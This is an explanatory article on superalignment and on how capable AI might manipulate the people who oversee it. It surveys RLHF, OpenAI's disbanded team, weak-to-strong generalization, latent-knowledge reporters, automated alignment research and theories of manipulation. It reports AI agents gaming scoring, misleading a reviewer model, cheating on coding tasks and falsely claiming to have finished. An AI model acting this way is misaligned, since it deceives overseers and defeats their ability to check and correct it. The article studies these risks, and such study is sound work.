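# Superalignment and the risk that highly capable AI manipulates human beliefs and decisions

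## What superalignment is and why human judgement matters to it

Superalignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend when the systems are much more capable than people and people can no longer reliably check their work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, popularized the word in July 2023 as the name of a research team. It closed the team ten months later, but researchers at other companies and at universities now use the word for the problem itself.

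Most proposed solutions depend at some point on a person's judgement. Somebody rates the system's answers, reads the test results or approves its release. A system that can change what that person believes or wants could pass all these checks and still be unsafe.

Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions, values and goals. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, distinguishes this from following an instruction literally. If a manager tells a system to reduce customer complaints and it deletes the complaint form, it has followed the instruction but not done what the manager intended.

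Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in 2014, and *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses his wording. No such system exists yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match people across many kinds of task.

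An overseer is the person whose judgement developers use to train, test or approve an AI system. Another AI system may help the overseer.

### How training relies on the rater

A standard way to align chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to IBM's *What is superalignment?*, it was OpenAI's main method for the GPT-3 and GPT-4 models behind ChatGPT. It has three steps:

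1. The model answers a prompt several times. It picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. People rate the answers, or choose the better of two. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the raters would say.
3. Training adjusts the first model so that answers with high ratings become more likely and answers with low ratings less likely.

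The essay Situational Awareness' *Superalignment* has a shorter version: the system "tries stuff", humans rate it, and training reinforces what they liked.

The rating is the only information about quality that enters this process. Training raises the ratings that answers get, but it improves the answers themselves only to the extent that raters give higher marks to better answers. For a short email, they mostly do. For a program of ten thousand lines, a rater may prefer a version that looks tidy but hides a flaw to one that looks clumsy but works. Training will then produce more tidy, flawed programs.

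Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, told Filan in the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that RLHF "fundamentally assumes that humans really understand what the system is doing in detail". If AI systems did as much research as millions of people, he said, nobody could look at all of it, and reviewers would miss important bugs.

Human supervision can also fail when there is little to review. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, describe a mediocre mathematician supervising an AI system that claims to have a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician has only one proof to read but can't tell whether it is correct. Hiring more reviewers helps in Leike's case but does little here, because a hundred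 mediocre mathematicians may all miss the same gap.

A rater can also misjudge work that they are able to check, because the answer may flatter them, sound more certain than it should, or mention only the evidence on one side. The output has then altered the judgement that was supposed to measure it. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, thinks training already pushes models this way. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) write that models trained with current methods want to score well, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to do so. That is a strong claim about what models want, and a high score alone doesn't show whether a model earned it by doing good work or by influencing the rater.

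### OpenAI's announcement of July 2023

Leike and Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, announced the team on July 5, 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) asks, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" It argues that this requires new research because existing techniques, including RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The existing techniques therefore "will not scale to superintelligence".

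Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical challenges. OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over those four years. The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then have it do most of the remaining work. Leike and Sutskever thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. They focused on superintelligence rather than AGI because they were unsure how fast AI would progress and preferred to prepare for the harder case.

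The plan still relies on human judgement in at least two places. Filan asked Leike how anyone would train an AI researcher on projects that take years to pay off. Leike answered that a person could judge whether a proposed direction seemed better than any they could have thought of themselves. The overseer would then have to recognise work above their own level, an ability that, according to the announcement, would eventually fall short.

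Human judgement is also part of how success is defined. According to a footnote to the announcement, solving the problem includes producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. It is hard to see what other standard a research field could use. But if AI systems do most of the research, they will also write many of the arguments, and an argument can convince people without being correct.

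Leike saw part of this danger. He told Filan that before handing research over to a system, developers would have to ask whether it would lie to them. He also wanted to measure a model's ability to persuade an engineer to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, outside the company. Another footnote to the announcement warns that models might one day detect and undermine supervision during training.

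OpenAI nonetheless put most effects of AI on people's minds outside the new team's remit. The announcement lists disinformation, addiction and overreliance, along with misuse, economic disruption and bias, as risks that other staff were already working on, while the new team would concentrate on the machine learning problem. This division of labour makes sense because disinformation and training methods require different expertise, but overreliance can affect supervision as well as products. Raters and reviewers may read a model's output all day, and if they come to over-rely on it, as customers can, their supervision fails.

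### What became of the team

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team, then about 25 people. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said that the team never got close to 20% and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had settled whether the 20% meant an equal share each year or, for example, very little for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Tech Brew later cited a *New Yorker* figure of about 1% to 2%. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

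The team published some research, including experiments in December 2023 on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, responded to Leike by describing different priorities. According to Kahn, they wanted more testing of the models then in development and less theoretical work on how to make much more powerful future models safe, which was the problem the team had been set up to solve.

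Gizmodo (2024) reported that other research groups at OpenAI would take over the work and that cofounder John Schulman would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. By August Schulman had also left. Fortune (2024) listed him among the departures, along with Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner. According to the blog history *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), Leike went to Anthropic, a rival company, and Sutskever founded a startup called Safe Superintelligence.

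OpenAI still does alignment research in late 2026 and posts some of it on its *Alignment Research Blog*. In July 2026 it placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title is VP of Research and Safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). OpenAI also had a separate seven-person mission alignment team, which promoted the company's mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported the team's end in early 2026.

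Much of the original agenda has moved elsewhere. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents as alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which came out of an Anthropic fellowship program and cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 plan. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on theoretical methods in case the present ones fail. In September 2026 he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Academics also work on superalignment, including in Beijing, where Zeng and several of his co-authors belong to a Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment.

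People inside the leading companies say openly that the problem is unsolved. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on it in *An Alien Mind* in September 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). Singh quotes his judgement that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* highlighted his fear that future systems might influence people directly. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote the same month that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

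Hubinger's worry is about future systems. Ten months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted under the name evhub (2025), he had called most current language models "pretty well aligned". The two statements are consistent if alignment gets harder as systems become more capable than their overseers. They also imply that good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence, since people can still check much of what today's models do.

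### Three meanings of the word

In 2023, OpenAI used "superalignment" to mean that AI systems follow human intent. This is the narrowest meaning in use and the easiest to apply, because it takes whatever people want as given. It leaves open whose intent counts and at what point, which matters because people's intentions can change when they talk to the system.

Kim and colleagues use a broader definition. They divide alignment into task competence, doing what the system is told, and value conformity, doing what it ought to do. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte* reports that Pachocki now draws a similar distinction between goal alignment and value alignment. Kim and colleagues use a function U to score how satisfactory a system's output is, counting competence and conformity together. An AI system A is aligned with a human H, in the ordinary sense, when |U(A) − U(H)| < ε for some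 small ε, meaning that it does about as well as the human would.

That can't work for superintelligence, where human performance is the minimum and no longer the target. Kim and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, capacity, which is the knowledge and skill inside a model whether or not the model uses it. They assume a system with far more capacity than any human, and define superalignment as the process of minimising |D(U) − D(C)| without changing capacity. D(U) is the gap between the system and humans in U, and D(C) is the gap in capacity. In other words, the system should behave as much better than people as its knowledge allows. Current models already fall short of their own knowledge, since they can often recognise harmful content and still fail to meet safety requirements.

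This definition seems to protect against manipulation only if a system is judged by U itself. Kim and colleagues assume a single "golden" U that stands for what is universally beneficial, so a system gains nothing by talking people into new preferences. But nobody has access to U, and Kim and colleagues say developers have to approximate it with human judgement or another model. Once human judgement stands in for U, a system can change its score by influencing that judgement.

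Zeng and colleagues expect that a superintelligent system would have no reason to keep conventional human values. They argue that humans and AI should instead shape their values together, so that people's values change as well as the AI's. Their proposal combines outside oversight, in which humans keep the final decision, with an attempt to build self-awareness and empathy into the system so that it cares about people without being told to. This is the most speculative of the three positions. It relies on machines having a sense of self, and no one can yet test it on a superintelligence.

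Co-alignment is also the position that has the most trouble with manipulation. Zeng and colleagues admit that a system that understands what people think and want well could use that understanding to escape oversight through deception, concealment and "persuasive manipulation". They also count change in human values as part of success, so an observer who sees people's values drift towards an AI system's can't tell from the drift alone whether co-alignment is working or has failed. Leaving the final decision to humans is a weak safeguard if the system has already changed their values.

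OpenAI's narrower definition has the same problem in more ordinary cases. A company's directors might want six months of safety tests before they release a new model. If the model helps prepare their briefing and selects the reassuring results, they might decide that two weeks is enough. When the company releases the model after two weeks, the model has done what the directors wanted after the briefing, but not what they wanted before it.

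Holding the system to the earlier intent would be a poor fix. The tests might have been unnecessary, and an adviser that is never allowed to change anyone's mind isn't much use. People often revise their plans for good reasons, and some of those reasons will come from AI systems. So any definition based on intent has to distinguish legitimate changes of mind from those caused by manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. In 2023, OpenAI asked how to make the system follow human intent, but took that intent as fixed. This leaves open what following human intent guarantees if the system can change it.

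## How researchers try to supervise systems smarter than themselves

A developer who can't judge a system's work still needs a signal to train it on. OpenAI's 2023 plan proposed two ways to get one. In the first, called scalable oversight, other AI systems would help people evaluate the work. In the second, people would supervise only the tasks they understand, while researchers study how the trained behaviour carries over, or generalizes, to tasks people don't understand. OpenAI hoped to use both methods to align its first automated researcher.

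The plan also included tests of the finished system. Automated tools would search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and the team would train misaligned models to see whether the tools detected them. Leike told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2023 that the tests had to stay separate from training, because a system trained on a test will pass it whether or not it is aligned.

### Helping the overseer

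Scalable oversight relies on work being easier to check than to produce. In Leike's example, an AI system writes a large codebase. A person would probably miss some of the bugs, but an AI assistant can point to a suspicious line, and the person can then check whether it is wrong. Finding bugs is also easier to supervise than writing the codebase, so developers could train the assistant with ordinary human ratings and use it to help judge the code.

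Another method is to break up the task. Nobody can read a million lines of code and say whether the program is safe, but one reviewer can check whether a single function deletes files, and another whether a module sends data to an outside server. The method then has to combine their answers into a verdict on the whole program. Debate uses a similar idea. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may only have to settle the one step they dispute.

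It is less clear that breaking up a task works for safety research itself. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that some of the parts still need difficult judgement. A reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one, and experts disagree about such questions. Breaking up the task helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question whether this is true of alignment research.

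The answers are also hard to recombine when they are probabilities that depend on each other. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the papers share an assumption and are wrong only when it is false, the chance is 20%. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time may find no mistake in any of them and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

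Even with better assistance, ratings don't reward exactly what developers want. Leike said RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that humans would find, but he wanted systems to avoid every mistake the systems themselves could recognise. As long as raters catch every mistake, both goals produce the same behaviour, so a developer can't tell which one the system has learned.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

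OpenAI's superalignment team tested what a strong model learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes. No superhuman model existed for people to supervise, so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small language model take the human's place and supervise a large one. They hoped the large model had already learned the relevant concepts from its original training on text. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code follows an instruction. The supervisor then only has to indicate which concept to use, and labels that are often wrong might be enough for that.

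For each task, they trained three models:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. This is the weak supervisor, and its labels contain errors.
2. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best the large model can do on the task.

They then measured how far the student got from the supervisor's score to the ceiling:

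Performance gap recovered (PGR) = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

With a supervisor at 60% accuracy, a student at 72% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. PGR measures how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student closes, not how accurate the student is. The student in this example gets 28% of answers wrong, but a student at 79.2% accuracy would also score 0.6 if its supervisor were at 78% and the ceiling were 80%.

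The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in training as the smallest. The results varied a lot by task:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as ethics, common sense and sentiment | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps; often above 0.5 for the largest students | A confidence term raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
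| Chess puzzles (finding the best first move) | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors; above 0.4 for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT (predicting which answer a person prefers) | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on unlabelled text from the task |

Student models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, even though they were trained only to copy their supervisors' labels. The weak result on reward modelling matters most for alignment because RLHF uses a reward model to stand in for human raters. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

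Plain training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label. The confidence term also reinforces the student's confidence in its own prediction, even when the label contradicts it. This helped most when the student was much stronger than the supervisor and slightly hurt when the two were close in ability. It should work when the student's guesses are better than the labels. Burns and colleagues could check whether they were because they had the correct answers, but an overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have them.

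The experiment may also have been too easy. Language models learn from text written by people, and people can do all these tasks, so the large models had probably seen good human answers to similar questions. A superhuman system's most useful knowledge might be something no person ever wrote down, which would make it harder to draw out.

### Predicting the overseer instead of the truth

This approach fails most seriously if the student learns what its supervisor would say. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, two years before OpenAI's experiment. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. The system considers many complicated sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some of these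 sequences keep the diamond safe, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and produce video that looks just as good.

The prediction model must contain some information about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They consider adding a second output to the model, the reporter, which uses the same internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

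Two very different reporters could come out of this training. The direct translator finds where the model represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. They agree until something happens that the person can't see:

| Is the diamond still there? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
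|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video undetectably | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If people label 1,000 simple cases correctly, both reporters match all the labels, so training on them doesn't favor either one. If people get 10 of the labels wrong, the direct translator matches only 990, while the human simulator matches all 1,000 because it also predicts the mistakes. Adding hard cases like the one in the last row widens this gap, because the person's label is wrong there.

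A human simulator would also reward deception. The reporter was supposed to warn people about plans that only look good. If it predicts what people will believe, it gives the same answer for a plan that fools them as for one that protects the diamond. More cameras or more attentive raters would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that get past them too.

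The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal for making training favour the direct translator. A human simulator ignores everything the camera doesn't show, so its answers should change less than a direct translator's when the model's internal state changes. Training could therefore reward answers that vary more. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video. Its answers would vary as much as required without being true.

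This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible situation in which a training method fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. The 2023 experiment offers mixed evidence. In all three tasks, students trained without the confidence term agreed with their supervisors often enough to show that they were copying some of their errors. When the student was much stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

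However, larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for human supervisors. A large model's training is unlikely to have taught it how small models go wrong, but models trained on human writing have been exposed to much of what people believe, including their mistakes. A future system may therefore be able to predict its human overseers much more easily than the students in 2023 could predict their supervisors.

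### AI agents as alignment researchers

OpenAI's third idea was to automate alignment research. Leike told Filan that speeding up the work could have a very large effect because alignment was still so "vague and confusing" and experts disagreed so much about what to try next. By 2026, AI agents were doing some of this research, on problems where a program could score the result. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias in other models with little human help.

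The next month, Anthropic published an attempt to automate weak-to-strong research, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, a task close to the one that had gone worst in 2023. They reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each with a different starting direction, and could share results on a forum. After five days, 800 agent-hours and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97.

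Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method carried over to two other tasks, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. This produced a half-point gain, which could have been chance. They suspect a better implementation might do more, but they found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were given.

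Some agents scored well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student pick it, ignoring the weak supervisor. On the coding task, one ran the programs to see which worked. Wen and colleagues disqualified these entries.

The 0.97 also depended on feedback that wouldn't be available in superalignment. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and after each one a server returned their PGR, which it calculated from the correct answers. With a superhuman system, there would be no correct answers to use. So the result is good evidence that agents can search for methods when someone else can score their attempts, but much weaker evidence that the methods would work when nobody can score the results.

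The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues had agents work on a broader set of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then propose a training method and write a short paper about it. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.

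A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 90% of the gap on one and 10% on the other gets only 30%, and a method that makes no progress on one gets zero. Methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities didn't count.

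The top method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used a tool called Petri to test a leading method for each failure in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every case, and so did larger models (up to 4.7 times the size) given the same training.

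For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. Agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

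Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest favored the agents. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150.

Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' work for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. One agent working on sycophancy planned to build training data that resembled the test and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the attempts to mislead the reviewer ranked in the top three for the failure the agent was working on, but they are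 small examples of an AI researcher trying to influence its overseer.

The last experiment came closest to OpenAI's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score partly measures how well it met its own target. The two models were also only two points apart on a general index of capability, at 156 and 158.

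### Aligning one generation at a time

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023) that automated alignment research needs a trustworthy AI system before it can produce one. He argued that an AI alignment researcher as capable as a person would already be a general AI system, possibly a dangerous one, and that OpenAI would have to align it without its help. If that system then aligns a second, and the second a third, errors pass from each system to the next, as in a "game of telephone". At every step, the system doing the aligning is also less capable than the one it aligns.

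Long chains worry him because small risks compound. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on its alignment intact, and no later generation recovers what was lost, the chance that all of it survives ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Leike replies that people only need to align the next generation of AI, which he called GPT-N+1, and that system can then help align its successor. He thinks this is much easier than directly aligning a vastly smarter system. In 2023 he said he had no answer to that harder problem and that people alive today might be unable to solve it. The first automated researcher doesn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try more ideas in parallel. He has also argued that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they couldn't adopt one from another person either.

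This makes the problem smaller at each step, but errors could still accumulate, as Mowshowitz pointed out, unless each generation repaired the flaws it inherited or the flaws stayed too small to matter. Mowshowitz suggested that if he pursued such a plan, he would start by trying to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. Burns and colleagues tried something similar a few months later. They put two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest, and trained each model on the labels of the one before. This clearly improved the results on chess. It helped only a little on the language tasks and didn't help on reward modelling, the task closest to judging what people want.

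Bowkis and colleagues make a stronger objection, because they grant Leike's starting point that the first agent isn't scheming, meaning that it doesn't pursue a hidden goal, and argue that the plan could still fail. To release each new generation, developers need to estimate how likely it is to be scheming. That estimate depends on judgements that people make badly, such as how well a laboratory test predicts behaviour in the world. An honest agent trained on those judgements will make mistakes, and the ones that remain will mostly be those that reviewers don't notice. The developers could then release a misaligned system and sincerely believe that they had good evidence it was safe.

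This also weakens Leike's comparison with human proposals. Human researchers want their colleagues' approval too, but they haven't been trained on huge numbers of approval ratings. Agents may also make kinds of mistakes that people don't expect, and they can produce far more work than anyone has time to review. Other sciences often correct their errors after a prediction fails, but with a powerful misaligned system, that failure could itself be catastrophic.

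Current models already make some of these mistakes, though people can still catch many of them. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that used impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%.

Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. They say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluations. For research that is hard to supervise, Bowkis and colleagues see two main options, generalization and scalable oversight. OpenAI wanted to use the same two methods to align the first automated researcher, so automation can't replace them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing both methods on questions that only experts can judge, and on finished research that a model hasn't seen.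 Such tests need somebody who knows the right answer, so they can show whether a method helps non-experts judge an expert's work, but not directly whether it helps the best experts judge a system that knows more than they do.

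## What separates manipulation from persuasion, in theory and in rules

A model's argument can change an overseer's mind by giving her a good reason or by manipulating her. She and outside observers may be unable to tell which happened. Researchers and regulators distinguish persuasion from manipulation in different ways, and they disagree even about simple cases.

Accounts of manipulation and persuasion mostly share a basic vocabulary. Influence covers anything that changes what a person believes or does. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own decision-making and that the person can in principle resist. This excludes coercion, which leaves someone only one acceptable option, for example by threatening them. Rational persuasion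 is open and relies on reasons, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation is covert and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by giving people false beliefs.

Some philosophers reserve "persuasion" for the rational kind. Jones and Bergen prefer a broader meaning that includes manipulation, partly because people and AI systems that try to change someone's mind often mix rational and manipulative methods. Research on AI persuasion generally does too. An experiment can therefore find a large persuasive effect without showing whether the AI achieved it with good arguments.

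Undue influence is an older legal term that courts use mostly in disputes over contracts and wills. It means exploiting another person's trust or dependence to get a decision that the person didn't freely make. A carer may talk a dependent patient into changing a will without lying, so a court has to look at the relationship as well as what the carer said. The same concern arises when someone relies on an AI system every day.

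One example shows where the main accounts of manipulation differ. A woman mentions to an AI adviser that she smokes. The adviser tells her, correctly, that smoking kills up to half of the people who never quit. The figure frightens her, and she stops smoking.

### Hidden influence

In 2019, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defined manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Unlike someone who gives in to a threat, a manipulated person doesn't fully understand why they acted, and may feel like a puppet when they find out.

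By this standard, the adviser isn't manipulating the woman if she can see that it is trying to get her to quit. She is afraid, but she knows what frightened her and can check the figure or ignore it. Now suppose a company selling nicotine patches pays for the adviser without her knowing. The adviser says the same true sentence, but it now serves a purpose she can't take into account. In a similar example from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, people understand why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings, but they would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put them there.

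*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. The study measures the effect by how far users' beliefs shift. This works in the experiment because the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden objective. Outside an experiment, a shift in belief looks the same whether or not the chatbot had a hidden objective.

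It is also hard to say how much of an influence must be hidden for it to count as manipulation. Most people don't know how a language model chooses its words, so some of its influence is always hidden from them. And some manipulation seems to happen in the open. A man who tells his sister that she will break their mother's heart if she moves abroad isn't hiding anything, but many people would call this a manipulative guilt trip. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would answer that if she gives in to pressure she can see and resist, she has acted on a bad reason but hasn't been manipulated. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) takes a middle position and treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

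The harder problem for AI is intention. A model might learn in training to frighten people because this earns it higher ratings, without anyone at the company wanting this or knowing about it. In that case no person has a secret plan to manipulate anyone, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the model to have one.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies manipulation that a system's designers never intended. It describes four features that a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't claim that they form a settled definition.

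A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram, a graph that connects the system's decisions to their effects in the world and to its reward. The incentive exists if a path from a decision to the reward runs through something about a person. If the adviser is rewarded for every day the woman doesn't smoke, the path runs from its message to her fear, then to her quitting, and then to the reward.

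An incentive to change what people believe can't be enough for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Such a system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless without one.

On one definition, a system has intent when people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, whether or not it is conscious. This definition distinguishes a system that frightens someone by accident from one that does so systematically. Researchers can test for intent by changing which tactics work and seeing whether the system adapts. For example, they could give an AI adviser that frightens smokers with statistics a smoker who ignores numbers but reacts strongly to photographs of damaged lungs. If the adviser switches to photographs, the fear is probably part of a plan. But researchers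 haven't agreed on how to measure intent, or on how much of it should count as manipulation.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. Coercion seems too strong a word for the guilt trip, since the sister can still move abroad.

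Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is easy for the smoker, who is better off, but much harder for an adviser whose users gradually become more conservative. Someone has to estimate how their views would have changed without the adviser, and then decide whether the difference is bad. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand how they would like a system to affect them, and afterwards whether they approve. But by the time people give the second answer, the system has already changed them. For example, directors who cut their safety tests short after a misleading briefing would probably approve of the briefing.

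The smoking adviser has an incentive and perhaps intent, but it isn't covert and does no harm. Carroll and colleagues give no rule for combining these four criteria, so their account doesn't settle whether the adviser is manipulative. They don't think graphic images of the dangers of smoking are clearly manipulative, even though such images can change behaviour without adding new information.

Another of their examples shows that true statements can be used to manipulate. Someone who wants to stop a passenger from boarding a plane could tell him about several recent crashes. The crashes all happened, but mentioning them falsely suggests that his flight is dangerous. The smoker and the passenger both hear true, frightening facts, but only the smoker's fear is in proportion to the danger.

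### Harm from the process and from the outcome

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, separate the harm done by a method from the harm done by its result. Most of them worked at Google, and Susser was a co-author. In their definition, an AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what someone does, believes or prefers.
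2. It does this by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to undermine the person's autonomy or the quality of their decision-making.

The definition doesn't mention intent, so applying it doesn't require knowing what a model intends. Manipulation harms a person's autonomy even when the result is good, and El-Sayed and colleagues call this process harm. Outcome harm is whatever damage follows from the new belief or decision. Rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. Someone might use sound nutritional advice to persuade a parent to cook a healthy meal, without either of them knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

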